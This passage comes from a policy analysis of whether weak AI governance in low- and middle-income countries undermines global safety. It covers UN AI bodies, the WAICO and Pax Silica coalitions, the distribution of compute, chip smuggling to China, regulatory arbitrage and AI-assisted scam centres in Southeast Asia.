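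The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is a smaller group that does more technical work. The United States promoted it, and its members jointly test frontier models, according to Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Kenya was the only LMIC among the founding members, which also included Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU.

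The network can help members agree on how to measure dangerous capabilities, but it cannot approve or block a model. Such agreement would be useful to a country that has to rely on foreign tests. Kenya's membership could therefore be more useful than signing another declaration, if Kenyan officials see results and methods that others do not. Its membership does not directly help its neighbours, and no low-income country is a member.

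### What the UN's two new bodies can do

In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a forum for governments, as the advisory body had recommended. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals, not as government representatives. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. This was a rare case in which LMICs had decisive influence in AI governance, since they make up most of the Assembly and the United States was outvoted despite having the most frontier developers.

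The panel assesses evidence, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does, and makes no policy recommendations. Its work could still matter to a ministry with no specialists, because an independent account of what models can do lets a government ask foreign companies better questions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), which includes a summary of a meeting of AI policy experts, reports that the panel's preliminary findings covered safety and security as well as capacity-building. The findings addressed many of the same issues as the International AI Safety Report, including biosecurity, and identified gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before release.

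The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, all governments can take part to discuss cooperation and share best practices and lessons. The proposed themes include safe, secure and trustworthy AI, though Brookings notes that governments ranked capacity-building first in the consultations.

A country can attend the Dialogue without having much voice or taking on any obligation. Lesotho, for instance, can send a diplomat to speak at the meeting, but she has no draft rule to amend and no vote to cast, and her government leaves with no new duties. El Salvador has more voice because its ambassador co-chairs the Dialogue with Estonia's, but the co-chairs can only shape and summarise the discussion. They cannot commit any country to anything.

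Some experts at the Brookings meeting nevertheless saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance. Others thought the discussion was too abstract. Both views are plausible, since forums without powers sometimes begin the work that leads to treaties, but this one has little time. The advisory body wanted two sessions a year, but the Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The scientific panel, by contrast, has a three-year term.

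Another new forum, the AI for Good Global Commission, brings leaders of LMICs together with AI companies. The International Telecommunication Union launched it in July 2026 with Rwanda's president and the head of the software company Salesforce. Its roughly 44 members include the leaders of Rwanda, Nigeria, Togo and Kazakhstan and executives from Nvidia, Google and Anthropic. Low-income countries such as Rwanda rarely get this kind of access, but the commission's priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, so it may not discuss dangerous models much.

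### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* reports that they included 10 African and 12 Asian countries, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Eight more countries (Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam) signed at the end of July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), an official Chinese notice reposted by Fudan University. The total has since reached 38.

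SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, lists 37 of the signatories in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Only Russia, Oman and Brunei are high-income. Mozambique and Sudan are low-income. India, Nigeria and Mexico are not on the list. SESEC relays a Chinese estimate that the 37 cover nearly half of the world's population, but a rough sum of their populations gives about 40%, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of that.

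Western commentary on African participation has been unreliable. SESEC names 13 African countries as WAICO participants, more than a third of its list and more than four times the number that signed at Bletchley. Experts at the Brookings meeting nevertheless described WAICO as having few African participants.

WAICO's Council makes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out. The organisation's priorities are building AI capacity, matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work. The agreement also mentions reducing risks and promoting safe and trustworthy AI, but the three priorities are mostly about access. At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. An Iranian official said some members had welcomed the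 idea.

Two academics in Shanghai, Hao Shinan and Liu Jiaqi, defend this emphasis in an opinion piece for ECNS (2026), a Chinese state news service. They cite the 118 countries as evidence that a small group has dominated the debate, and argue that for most of the Global South AI is more an opportunity than a risk. They also mention a Chinese pledge of 5,000 training and seminar places for developing countries over five years. Divided equally among 118 countries, that would give each eight or nine places a year. These could be valuable to a small ministry if the courses taught officials to inspect AI systems, but would do much less for enforcement if they taught officials to use Chinese products.

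Members have begun to ratify the agreement creating the World AI Cooperation Organization, and China was the first to approve it, as EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported in November. Russia's government accepted it later that month, according to *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026), from the state broadcaster's site Вести.ru. It is less clear whether the agreement is in force. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), from the Russian business site Клерк.ру, gives 26 November as the agreement's effective date but gives the same date for Russia's decree accepting it, so the site may have confused the two.

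Western governments have responded to WAICO mainly by not joining. None of the 37 named signatories belongs to the G7 or the EU. A commentary published by Ludovika says the US stayed out because it is hostile to AI regulation, and the EU because its approach is probably incompatible with WAICO's. These are an outsider's explanations, and the host country is the main rival of the US and a strategic competitor of the EU, which is reason enough for either to stay out.

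The United States also has its own coalition, Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI technology and rare earths. Ten partners, including three LMICs (Argentina, El Salvador and Kazakhstan), joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026. According to Brookings, many participants want reassurance that they will keep access to American frontier models, after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. The coalition's declaration is not binding, and Pax Silica, like WAICO, focuses more on access to the technology than on its safety.

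Many LMICs seem to be avoiding a choice between the two coalitions, which could become rival blocs. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Georgia has signed both the WAICO agreement and the Council of Europe treaty. Kenya helped to found the network of safety institutes, and Brazil adheres to the OECD principles, yet both have signed up to WAICO. A government that wants computing power, training and a say in the rules has good reason to join every initiative it is invited to, especially when none requires much of it.

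### Who is bound on catastrophic risk

None of these bodies obliges its members to prevent a catastrophe caused by AI. The Bletchley and Seoul declarations address the danger most directly, but they are voluntary. The Council of Europe treaty will be binding, but it is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A government could argue that a model that could help create a pandemic threatens the right to life and so falls under the treaty. Even if the other parties agreed, they could not penalise a state that let a company release such a model. Older treaties cover some of the same harms. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, obliges states to prohibit biological weapons whatever tools people use to make them, but it sets no duties for AI developers.

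Chatham House, a British research institute, argues that enforceable agreements are currently untenable for both the United States and China. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it has no incentive to accept international constraints. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. If this is right, bringing the remaining LMICs into international forums would make those forums more representative but would not produce a binding safety regime, because the two most important governments would still refuse to join one.

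The EU's AI Act is the closest existing thing to such a regime. Its rules for general-purpose models apply in 27 countries and carry fines. All 27 are now high-income, and only Bulgaria was an LMIC when the EU adopted the Act in May 2024. LMICs are best represented in the UN Dialogue and WAICO, but neither requires governments to restrict dangerous models.

No global regime against catastrophic AI risk exists yet, so a low- or middle-income country cannot undermine one. Such a country could still weaken the protection that national and European rules provide if dangerous activity moved there to escape those rules or arose there beyond their reach.

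## Whether chips, data centres and developers move to weakly governed countries

A frontier developer that left the United States or Europe for a country with laxer rules would still need chips, electricity, staff, capital and customers. NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order* cites a 2025 analysis in which one leading supercomputer used 200,000 AI chips and cost more than $7 billion, about half of Rwanda's annual GDP. Such a supercomputer can draw 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 homes. The record for power capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to *AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI.

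| Need | Main suppliers today | What a lightly governed LMIC could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | American designers and a Taiwanese manufacturer | No leading chips of its own, so it must import them or rent access |
| Electricity | Large grids and dedicated power plants | Land and power in some middle-income countries, seldom in low-income ones |
| Staff | Research hubs, mainly in the United States and China | Many engineers in India, far fewer in most other countries |
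| Capital | Large technology companies and wealthy investors | Tax breaks, but rarely billions of dollars |
| Customers | Businesses and consumers in rich countries and China | Many users, most of whom can pay little |

Chips are the hardest of these to find elsewhere, because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. Capital is nearly as concentrated. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute clusters this year.

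The best things an LMIC can offer are land and electricity, which attract data centres more than developers. A company can train a model in Malaysia while its researchers, managers and bank accounts stay in California or Beijing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions about its own data that a supercomputer's location doesn't necessarily determine who uses it.

### Where the compute is

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that, since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made in China. A Hindi-language explainer from ABP Live, an Indian broadcaster's news site, puts India's share at 1.6%.

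| Country | Income group | Share of AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| United States | High | 72% |
| China | Upper-middle | About 10% |
| India | Lower-middle | 1.6% |
| All others | Mixed | About 16% (the remainder) |

Most of the remainder is probably in rich countries in Europe, East Asia and the Gulf. *How emerging economies are changing the AI race* (2026), an opinion piece in the Emirati newspaper The National, says the Global South without China and India hosts less than 3% of the world's high-performance computing capacity. It gives no source, and high-performance computing includes machines that do no AI work. If its "Global South" includes the Gulf states, the share in LMICs is smaller. If 3% is a rough ceiling for LMICs other than China and India, LMICs together have less than 15% of AI compute, and China has more than two-thirds of that.

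In the earlier example with three invented countries, strengthening governance in the weakly governed country C removed more risk than strengthening it in A only if C hosted more than about 10% of the risky activity. If C hosted 3%, strengthening its governance would remove about a quarter as much risk as strengthening A's. Compute is a reasonable proxy for risky activity when the risk comes from training frontier models, but a poor one for misuse, since a fraudster needs very little compute.

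The recent trend doesn't suggest that compute is moving to weakly governed countries. ABP Live reports an Epoch AI finding that the United States received about 78% of the AI capacity added worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than its share of total capacity. This is only weak evidence about how developers would respond to strict rules, however, because the United States has few federal AI rules that they could avoid by leaving.

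Most countries have no compute for developers to rent. An Oxford University count, reported in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, found that public cloud companies offered AI chips in 33 countries. Of these, 24 had chips suitable for training models and nine had only chips for running finished ones. Brazil was the only host in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa, so no low-income African country had any. The count leaves out clusters that companies or governments keep for themselves.

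*Compute North vs. Compute South*, an earlier paper by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins of the Oxford team, starts from the idea that a state can govern AI through the computers on its territory, for instance by setting conditions on who may use them. It calls countries with training chips the Compute North, those with chips mainly for running models the Compute South, and the rest the Compute Desert. A government in the Compute Desert has no training runs on its territory to oversee, so it can't inspect one or shut one down.

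### Malaysia, India, Brazil and Kenya

Malaysia, an upper-middle-income country, has become one of the main data centre hubs in Southeast Asia. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that Amazon and Microsoft have opened or announced cloud regions there. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of American export controls, the technology analyst Jimmy Goodrich describes two neighbouring sites where the Malaysian company YTL Power was building data centres. One was to hold a large Nvidia cluster, and GDS, which Goodrich calls a Chinese company, was operating the other. Malaysian law applies to both data centres. American law also applies to the chips and any American operator, and Chinese law applies to the Chinese companies.

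ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, is the clearest example of a major developer moving work to another middle-income country because of a rule. NDTV relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that ByteDance uses 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud partner, which American rules allow. The rule that led to the move was an American restriction on selling chips to China, and was unrelated to how carefully ByteDance tests its models. ByteDance is still subject to Chinese law, so moving work to Malaysia did not free it from China's AI rules.

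According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, India's cloud regions belong to Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. ABP Live reports that Google, Amazon and Microsoft have announced more than $67.5 billion of investment in AI and cloud infrastructure there. The largest Indian-owned project is a one-gigawatt data centre that Reliance Industries plans to build in Gujarat. Epoch AI lists the planned opening as 2027 and the chip supplier as Nvidia. Because Reliance would own the hardware, the United States would have no American parent company to regulate, but it could still restrict the supply of new chips.

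Brazil and Kenya have attracted foreign companies with renewable power. TikTok said in December 2025 that it would invest more than 200 billion reais in a data centre in Ceará, in north-eastern Brazil. In May 2024, Microsoft and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, announced a $1 billion package for Kenya that included a geothermal-powered data centre. Both projects are announced plans, and the Kenyan site would mostly serve cloud customers. If it is built as planned, Kenya will be able to inspect the building, and the US government will still be able to regulate Microsoft and its American chips.

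Mixed domestic and foreign control is common. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes sovereignty over compute as a range, from full domestic control to "managed interdependence" with foreign providers. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States and estimated that American companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment, though it calls this an initial estimate from public data. The weighting makes larger projects count for more, which is sensible if the aim is to approximate computing power.

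### The flow of restricted chips to China

The best-documented leak in AI policy is the flow of American chips to China. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, into China by the end of 2025. That would be roughly 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's total.

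The estimate combines two others, one based on reported cases of chips leaving legal supply chains (a median of about 530,000) and one based on the Chinese resale market (about 700,000). Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. At the top of that range, most of China's AI compute would have been smuggled.

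Several of the countries involved in chip smuggling are LMICs. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI found signs of much more smuggling in trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Some of this gap may come from how the two countries classify goods. But the shipments C4ADS identified are worth less than half a percent of the gap, even though they cover three countries and a longer period, so most smuggled chips probably don't appear in public shipment records.

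Chips also leak from rich countries. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's table of alleged chip diversions. One involves employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, and the other involves Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore. Both are allegations, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. If the Supermicro case is proven, chips will have leaked from a company against which the US government could easily enforce its own export rule.

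Malaysia responded fairly quickly once the United States pressed it. Fortune (2025) reported in March that Washington had asked the country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and that two Malaysian ministers had formed a task force to tighten the rules. In June, Fortune reported that the government was checking claims that a Chinese company was training models in Malaysian data centres. On 14 July 2025, Malaysia used a 2010 trade law to begin requiring a permit for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance American AI chips, with at least 30 days' notice to the authorities.

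Malaysia therefore had the legal authority but lacked a strong enough reason to use it, so the problem was more one of will than capacity. Customs officers still need to know what to look for when they check permits, so training could help now that the government wants to act. Epoch AI's trade comparison mixes months before and after the permit rule, so it can't show whether the rule has reduced smuggling.

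Export permits also don't stop people in China from using chips in Malaysia over the internet. Epoch AI says American rules generally allow this, subject to end-use restrictions and checks against sanctions lists. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including remote access, and identifies remote access and smuggling as the two biggest sources of uncertainty. Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute, argues that Washington should treat Malaysia as a "compute neutral" whose choices about AI infrastructure will determine whether American export controls work.

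The United States has meanwhile loosened its export controls. In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped its predecessor's plan to cap chip exports to most countries, including nearly all LMICs. In January 2026 it began reviewing licences to sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the H100, case by case. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, one condition is that the exports must not reduce the semiconductor capacity available to American customers. Epoch AI is unsure how much this has changed legal shipments. Chinese companies that can buy more chips legally have less reason to smuggle them, so smuggling could fall even if enforcement doesn't improve.

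The case supports the first conclusion of the leaky-bucket argument, since weak controls in transit countries have undermined a policy that the US government considers important. It gives less support to the second conclusion, because the chips end up in China, which has ample governance capacity, and the policy was designed mainly to preserve an American lead. Whether stopping the smuggling would make AI safer depends on whether that lead does.

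### How governments and companies respond to each other

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model AI regulation as a game in which governments and companies move in turn:

1. A government decides whether to regulate AI to address harm to its citizens.
2. If it regulates, each company decides whether to comply or evade.
3. If companies evade, the government either tolerates this or increases enforcement, for example by extending its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home.
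4. A company can then withdraw from the market altogether.

The game can end with no regulation, compliance, partial evasion (some companies evade while others comply), or withdrawal. Lancieri and colleagues expect partial evasion where a government lacks the technical capacity or political will to close loopholes, which matches the distinction in premise 3. They also note that a government may choose not to regulate because enforcement would cost too much.

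Suppose a hypothetical company earns $100 million a year in a country. Complying with a new rule costs $30 million, while evading it costs $10 million plus a $200 million fine if the regulator catches the company. Complying would leave it with $70 million, and evading would leave it with $90 million minus the expected fine. The company therefore complies if the chance of getting caught is above 10%.

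Now suppose the company earns only $20 million in a smaller country, with the same costs and the same fine. It would lose $10 million by complying, so it never complies. It evades if the chance of getting caught is below 5% and leaves if the chance is higher. Training the smaller country's inspectors would therefore drive the company out of the market without making it operate more safely elsewhere.

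The result changes if the smaller country adopts a standard that the company already meets for a larger market. If complying then costs only $2 million extra, it is cheaper than evading, even when the company is certain not to get caught. Small states therefore have a good reason to align their rules with a large market's, although they give up some control over what the rules contain.

The model's first step also points to a problem that training can't solve. A government that considers only harm to its own citizens has little reason to pay for rules that protect foreigners. It could have excellent inspectors and still decide not to regulate an activity whose victims live abroad. Outsiders would have to offer it something in return or pressure it, as the United States did with Malaysia.

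When several governments regulate AI at once, they also compete for investment. Lancieri and colleagues consider four possible results: many national regimes that tolerate some arbitrage, international harmonisation, one powerful jurisdiction setting the standard for everyone, and a world split into separate AI markets. They expect "strategic fragmentation", in which governments insist on their own rules where they care most and cooperate selectively elsewhere. They also suggest that American deregulation may encourage companies to move their operations to the United States. In that example, the country with the laxer rules also has the most frontier developers and most of the compute.

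### Whether companies leave

A company can stop selling in a country without moving its laboratory, but the leaky-bucket argument depends on the laboratory, or at least the training, moving. Most of the evidence is about companies withdrawing from markets. Lancieri and colleagues cite Google, which pulled out of China rather than comply with its censorship laws, and Meta and Apple, which delayed or avoided launching AI products in Europe. All three companies kept their main operations in the United States.

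A developer's withdrawal from a country can also be brief. When Italy's privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks, then made changes to satisfy the regulator and restored access. Italy is a large, rich market, though, and a small island state might have waited much longer.

Privacy law provides a clearer case of arbitrage. In 2018, shortly before the EU's new privacy law took effect, Facebook changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America would have contracts with the company in California instead of its Irish subsidiary. This put them beyond the reach of the new law, and many of them lived in LMICs. Facebook made the change without moving any engineers, and the laxer jurisdiction was the United States.

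Ireland is another example. Lancieri and colleagues say that technology companies captured its privacy regulator, so that it served their interests, and prevented it from enforcing the EU's law. Whether or not "captured" is fair, Ireland shows that a rich country with capable courts can be a weak point in a regime that covers 27 countries.

There is a longer record of how environmental law affects where companies locate. A 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that strict environmental rules slightly discourage companies from building plants where the rules apply, mostly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. Transport costs, nearby customers and the quality of local workers mattered more. Data centres resemble those energy-intensive industries more than AI laboratories do, so we should expect data centres to be more mobile.

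Data centres may move abroad for reasons that have little to do with AI rules. The Carnegie Endowment describes limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition as growing constraints in the United States, while Gulf states offer energy and capital. A country could host more AI activity for these reasons without advertising lax safety rules.

No frontier developer is publicly known to have moved its main operations to an LMIC to escape AI safety rules. Binding rules for frontier models are still new and mostly mild, so companies have had little reason to try. But the environmental evidence and developers' needs both suggest that such moves would be rare. Premise 2 is therefore weak for frontier training in poor countries. It is more plausible for data centres in middle-income countries, and for schemes like Nussbaum's, in which a company moves only the part of its business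 that causes legal trouble.

### Rules that follow a developer abroad

The main reply to fears of relocation is that a government can tie its rules to something the developer can't leave behind. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU market, no matter where the company trained it. US export controls on chips apply to American technology even after it has left the country. A government can also use its authority over a parent company to regulate what the company does abroad.

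The third method reaches a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American cloud and internet companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* argues that regulating operators would complement export controls, because it works on chips already in foreign data centres. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes requiring cloud companies to establish who is renting large amounts of compute. ChinaTalk also calls for such a scheme, because the American government can't otherwise tell how Chinese companies use rented chips.

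These methods extend abroad only the rules that a government has already made. If Washington does not require safety tests at home, its control over chips and parent companies will not lead to safety tests in Malaysia. The methods also do little about people who run downloaded models.

Another weakness of market access is that companies can give up the market. Lancieri and colleagues doubt that the EU's AI Act will set a worldwide standard as easily as its phone charger rule, which led Apple to switch to USB-C everywhere.

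### A state-backed developer and a rich haven

These rules are least likely to work on a state-backed project, because its owner may care more about independence than profit. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, plans data centres of up to 500 megawatts with several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years, according to Epoch AI's list. The EU has limited influence over a company that can survive on Saudi government contracts, and Humain has no American parent company. The remaining source of leverage is its supply of chips. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that countries that depend on foreign companies risk having their access restricted or revoked in response to geopolitical shifts.

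Cutting off new chips would work slowly, because Humain could keep using those it had already received, including to run dangerous models. But Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continued, the record would be 16 times higher after 28 months, and a project that received no new chips would fall far behind the frontier.

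Chinese chips are not yet a good substitute for American ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't obtain foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A government that wanted to train frontier models without American chips would have to compete with Chinese companies for this small supply, and a low-income country would have almost no chance of succeeding.

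The United Arab Emirates, a rich country whose AI rules are mostly voluntary, comes closer to a haven. G42 is building a campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually use five gigawatts of power, and several American companies will help operate it. One gigawatt is for Stargate UAE, a project with OpenAI. According to The National, the UAE wants to become a deployment hub for the Middle East, Africa and South Asia, so models run there could reach hundreds of millions of people in LMICs.

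The United States has more legal power over this campus than over almost any other foreign site, because it can regulate both the chips and the American operators. OpenAI would also remain subject to California's transparency rules, which apply to the developer wherever its data centres are. But the American government helped to promote the project, and the presidents of both countries attended its unveiling, so strict safety conditions would require a change of policy in Washington or Abu Dhabi.

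## Misuse and exposure where enforcement is weak

Much of the harm people do with AI does not require a developer to relocate. A criminal group can subscribe to a commercial chatbot, a university can publish a specialised biological tool, and anyone can download an open-weight model. Public bodies in poorer countries are also targets, and attacks on them sometimes spread abroad. Weak local enforcement is to blame for a harm only if stronger enforcement would have prevented it.

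### Scam centres in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos

Scam centres are offices or walled compounds where large teams defraud strangers online, mostly through fake romances and fake investments. The criminals who run them need buildings, workers, a way to launder money and a low risk of arrest, but their victims can live anywhere. UN News (2026) describes how a retired professor in Melbourne and his wife lost more than $2.5 million to a convincing adviser with a British accent.

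Published estimates of the industry's size measure different things. The Nation's *Cyberfraud in the Mekong reaches inflexion point, UNODC reveals* reports an April 2025 profit estimate from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). AP's *International criminal groups use technology to expand in and beyond Asia* (2026) reports UNODC's July 2026 estimate of victims' losses. Lucente (2026), in *The Crime & Justice Quarterly*, a review for the UN's crime research institute, cites figures for revenue and for fraud worldwide.

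| What the estimate counts | Amount per year | Relayed by |
|---|---|---|
| Profits of scam centres in Southeast Asia | Just under $40 billion | The Nation |
| Revenue of scam operations worldwide | About $64 billion, including over $43.8 billion in the Mekong region | Lucente |
| Scam losses in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand, 2025 | $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion | AP |
| American losses to operations in Southeast Asia, 2024 | $10 billion | UN News |
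| All financial fraud worldwide, 2025 | $442 billion | Lucente |

The $64 billion figure, which Lucente takes from a February 2026 report by the UN human rights office, dates back to at least May 2024. Stimson Center's *The Accountability Gap* cites the same number from a study the United States Institute of Peace published that month. The figure therefore can't show whether the industry has grown since then.

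UNODC's loss estimates are better evidence of growth. UNODC (2024) put losses for 2023 at $18 billion to $37 billion. Losses more than doubled even from the top of that range to the bottom of the new range for 2025, though part of the increase comes from adding Australia and New Zealand. The totals also include scams run from elsewhere. The Straits Times' *Online scam losses in Asia-Pacific region up to $147 billion in 2025* reports that China, South Korea and Taiwan had the largest losses in the region. Whatever the exact total, the harm clearly crosses borders, as premise 1 requires.

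### How much AI adds to the fraud

Nobody has measured how much of this fraud depends on AI. AP reports that criminals use generative AI to write phishing messages, fake video and voice calls in real time, and translate conversations with victims. Lucente finds no systematic, comparable evidence of how widely criminals use such tools or how much the tools help them, partly because police and victim records rarely capture AI use.

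The statistics in circulation on AI-enabled scams mostly measure other things. TechRadar's *UN warns massive billion-dollar fraud networks are on the rise* cites a rise of over 600% in the first half of 2024, but this was in mentions of deepfake content, not in scams. CoinGeek's *Southeast Asia scam losses reach $114.1B* gives a 42% rise for deepfakes, automation and malvertising (spreading malware through advertising networks) combined. OCCRP's *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy* gives the same 42% for malvertising alone, which doesn't require AI.

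Lucente also cites an INTERPOL finding that AI-enhanced fraud is substantially more profitable than traditional fraud. This may be true, but well-organised groups probably adopt AI earlier and would earn more even without it.

AI seems to help scammers without having replaced them, though the evidence from recruitment is rough. The UN human rights office estimates that at least 300,000 people work in the scam industry, many of them under coercion. The Straits Times reports that AI translation has made new audiences easier to reach, yet recruiters still advertise for speakers of languages such as Polish, Dutch and Norwegian.

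According to The Straits Times' *Crime gangs snare more than $88 billion in scams in Asia-Pacific*, UNODC expects criminal groups to use agentic AI, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision, to find and manipulate victims. If this let a gang operate with five people and a rented server, it would be much harder to find than one with a compound and a thousand workers, and police capacity would matter more than it does now.

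### Complicity and capacity

In Cambodia, political protection seems to have hindered enforcement more than a shortage of police has. The Straits Times' *Cambodia wants to shed its scam image* reports that the United States has sanctioned two sitting senators, Ly Yong Phat and Kok An, over links to scam operations and human trafficking. Neither has been prosecuted. Chhay Sinarith, the minister in charge of the anti-scam campaign, says that investigations take time and that suspicion alone does not justify enforcement. The government has acted against some less prominent people. The Vietnamese newspaper report *Campuchia triệt phá 86 ổ lừa đảo trực tuyến* (Báo Gia Lai, 2026) mentions four cases involving 15 officials and law enforcement officers suspected of helping scammers.

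The speed of Cambodia's crackdown also suggests that the government could have acted earlier. International pressure grew in late 2025, after a South Korean student died in a compound and the United States indicted the founder of a Cambodian conglomerate. The Straits Times' *Cambodia revokes 18 Prince-linked casino licences as scam crackdown rolls on* gives the government's figures for July 2025 to October 2026: action at 972 suspected locations, 568 court cases, and 5,032 suspects charged and in pretrial detention. Malaysia similarly had the power to require permits for AI chips before it had a strong enough reason to do so.

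Lack of capacity is a better explanation in some other places. The Stimson Center attributes the industry's growth partly to limited law enforcement capacity where the centres are concentrated. In Myanmar, many centres operate in border areas controlled by armed groups, some of which profit from them, so the central government could not simply send inspectors. In Laos, a private casino operator has long had wide influence over the special economic zone best known for scams. Police training would not restore the state's authority in either place.

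Even willing police may be unable to trace the money. Officers in the region need specialised training to identify, seize and recover cryptocurrency, according to Delphine Schantz, UNODC's regional representative, quoted by CoinGeek. Outsiders could provide that training. But UNODC also calls corruption the "primary enabler" of technology-driven organised crime in the region, and a corrupt officer who learned to trace cryptocurrency might sell that skill to the scammers.

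### What the crackdowns achieved

In August 2026 Cambodia claimed that it no longer hosted any large scam compounds, according to ABC News' *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026). Báo Gia Lai reports that the authorities shut 86 large centres. The same officials warn that scammers have moved to rented houses, flats, guesthouses, vehicles and cafés.

UNODC's view is less favourable. Seong Jae Shin, one of its analysts, told AP, "They were destroyed, but none of the operations stopped." He added that the scammers have gone underground, so the authorities now find it much harder to crack down.

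The government counted 5,778 people charged and detained by the end of September 2026 but only 5,032 by the end of October. The number may have fallen because some people were released, or the two counts may use different definitions.

The seizures look small beside the industry's income. AP reports that Cambodia said it had seized $1 billion in assets from one alleged network, a little over 2% of the industry's estimated revenue in the Mekong region for a single year, although Cambodia accounts for only part of that revenue. AP also found no evidence of action against the political and business elites who, according to members of the US Congress, helped the industry flourish.

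The crackdown also hurt many workers. AP describes tens of thousands of people leaving the compounds, many without passports or money. Some slept on the streets because the government forbade landlords to house them. Experts told AP that the government does too little to identify trafficking victims among them. According to UNODC, some former workers take their skills home and join criminal networks in Africa and the Balkans. Better screening and support might therefore help victims and reduce future fraud.

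UNODC says that gangs have also moved their centres from countries such as Myanmar and Laos to East Timor, Pacific island states and parts of Africa, and calls their search for weak governance "jurisdiction shopping". This supports premise 2 much more strongly than anything known about frontier developers, because the gangs are actually moving to weakly governed countries. But UNODC does not say what share of the industry has moved. Its loss estimates are for 2025, before most of Cambodia's crackdown, so they can't show whether it has reduced fraud overall.

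### Whether better governance would have stopped the scams

Honest enforcement in Cambodia would probably have prevented many of the largest compounds, since a building with a thousand captive workers is hard to hide. It might not have reduced fraud as much, because the gangs could have started in another country. Moving is still expensive, though, because gangs have to find new buildings, bribe new officials and recruit again, and a villa can't hold as many workers as a compound.

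GI-TOC's *Scam centres* (2026), a report by a network that studies organised crime, recommends diplomatic and economic pressure on countries where political protection lets centres operate, and closer cooperation with countries that are vulnerable to displaced centres. This distinction is sensible because East Timor may need investigators and financial supervisors before the gangs become well established, while Cambodia's senior politicians need a reason to stop protecting their associates. Early help in East Timor resembles strengthening country C before risky activity moves there, the case where the leaky-bucket argument was most persuasive.

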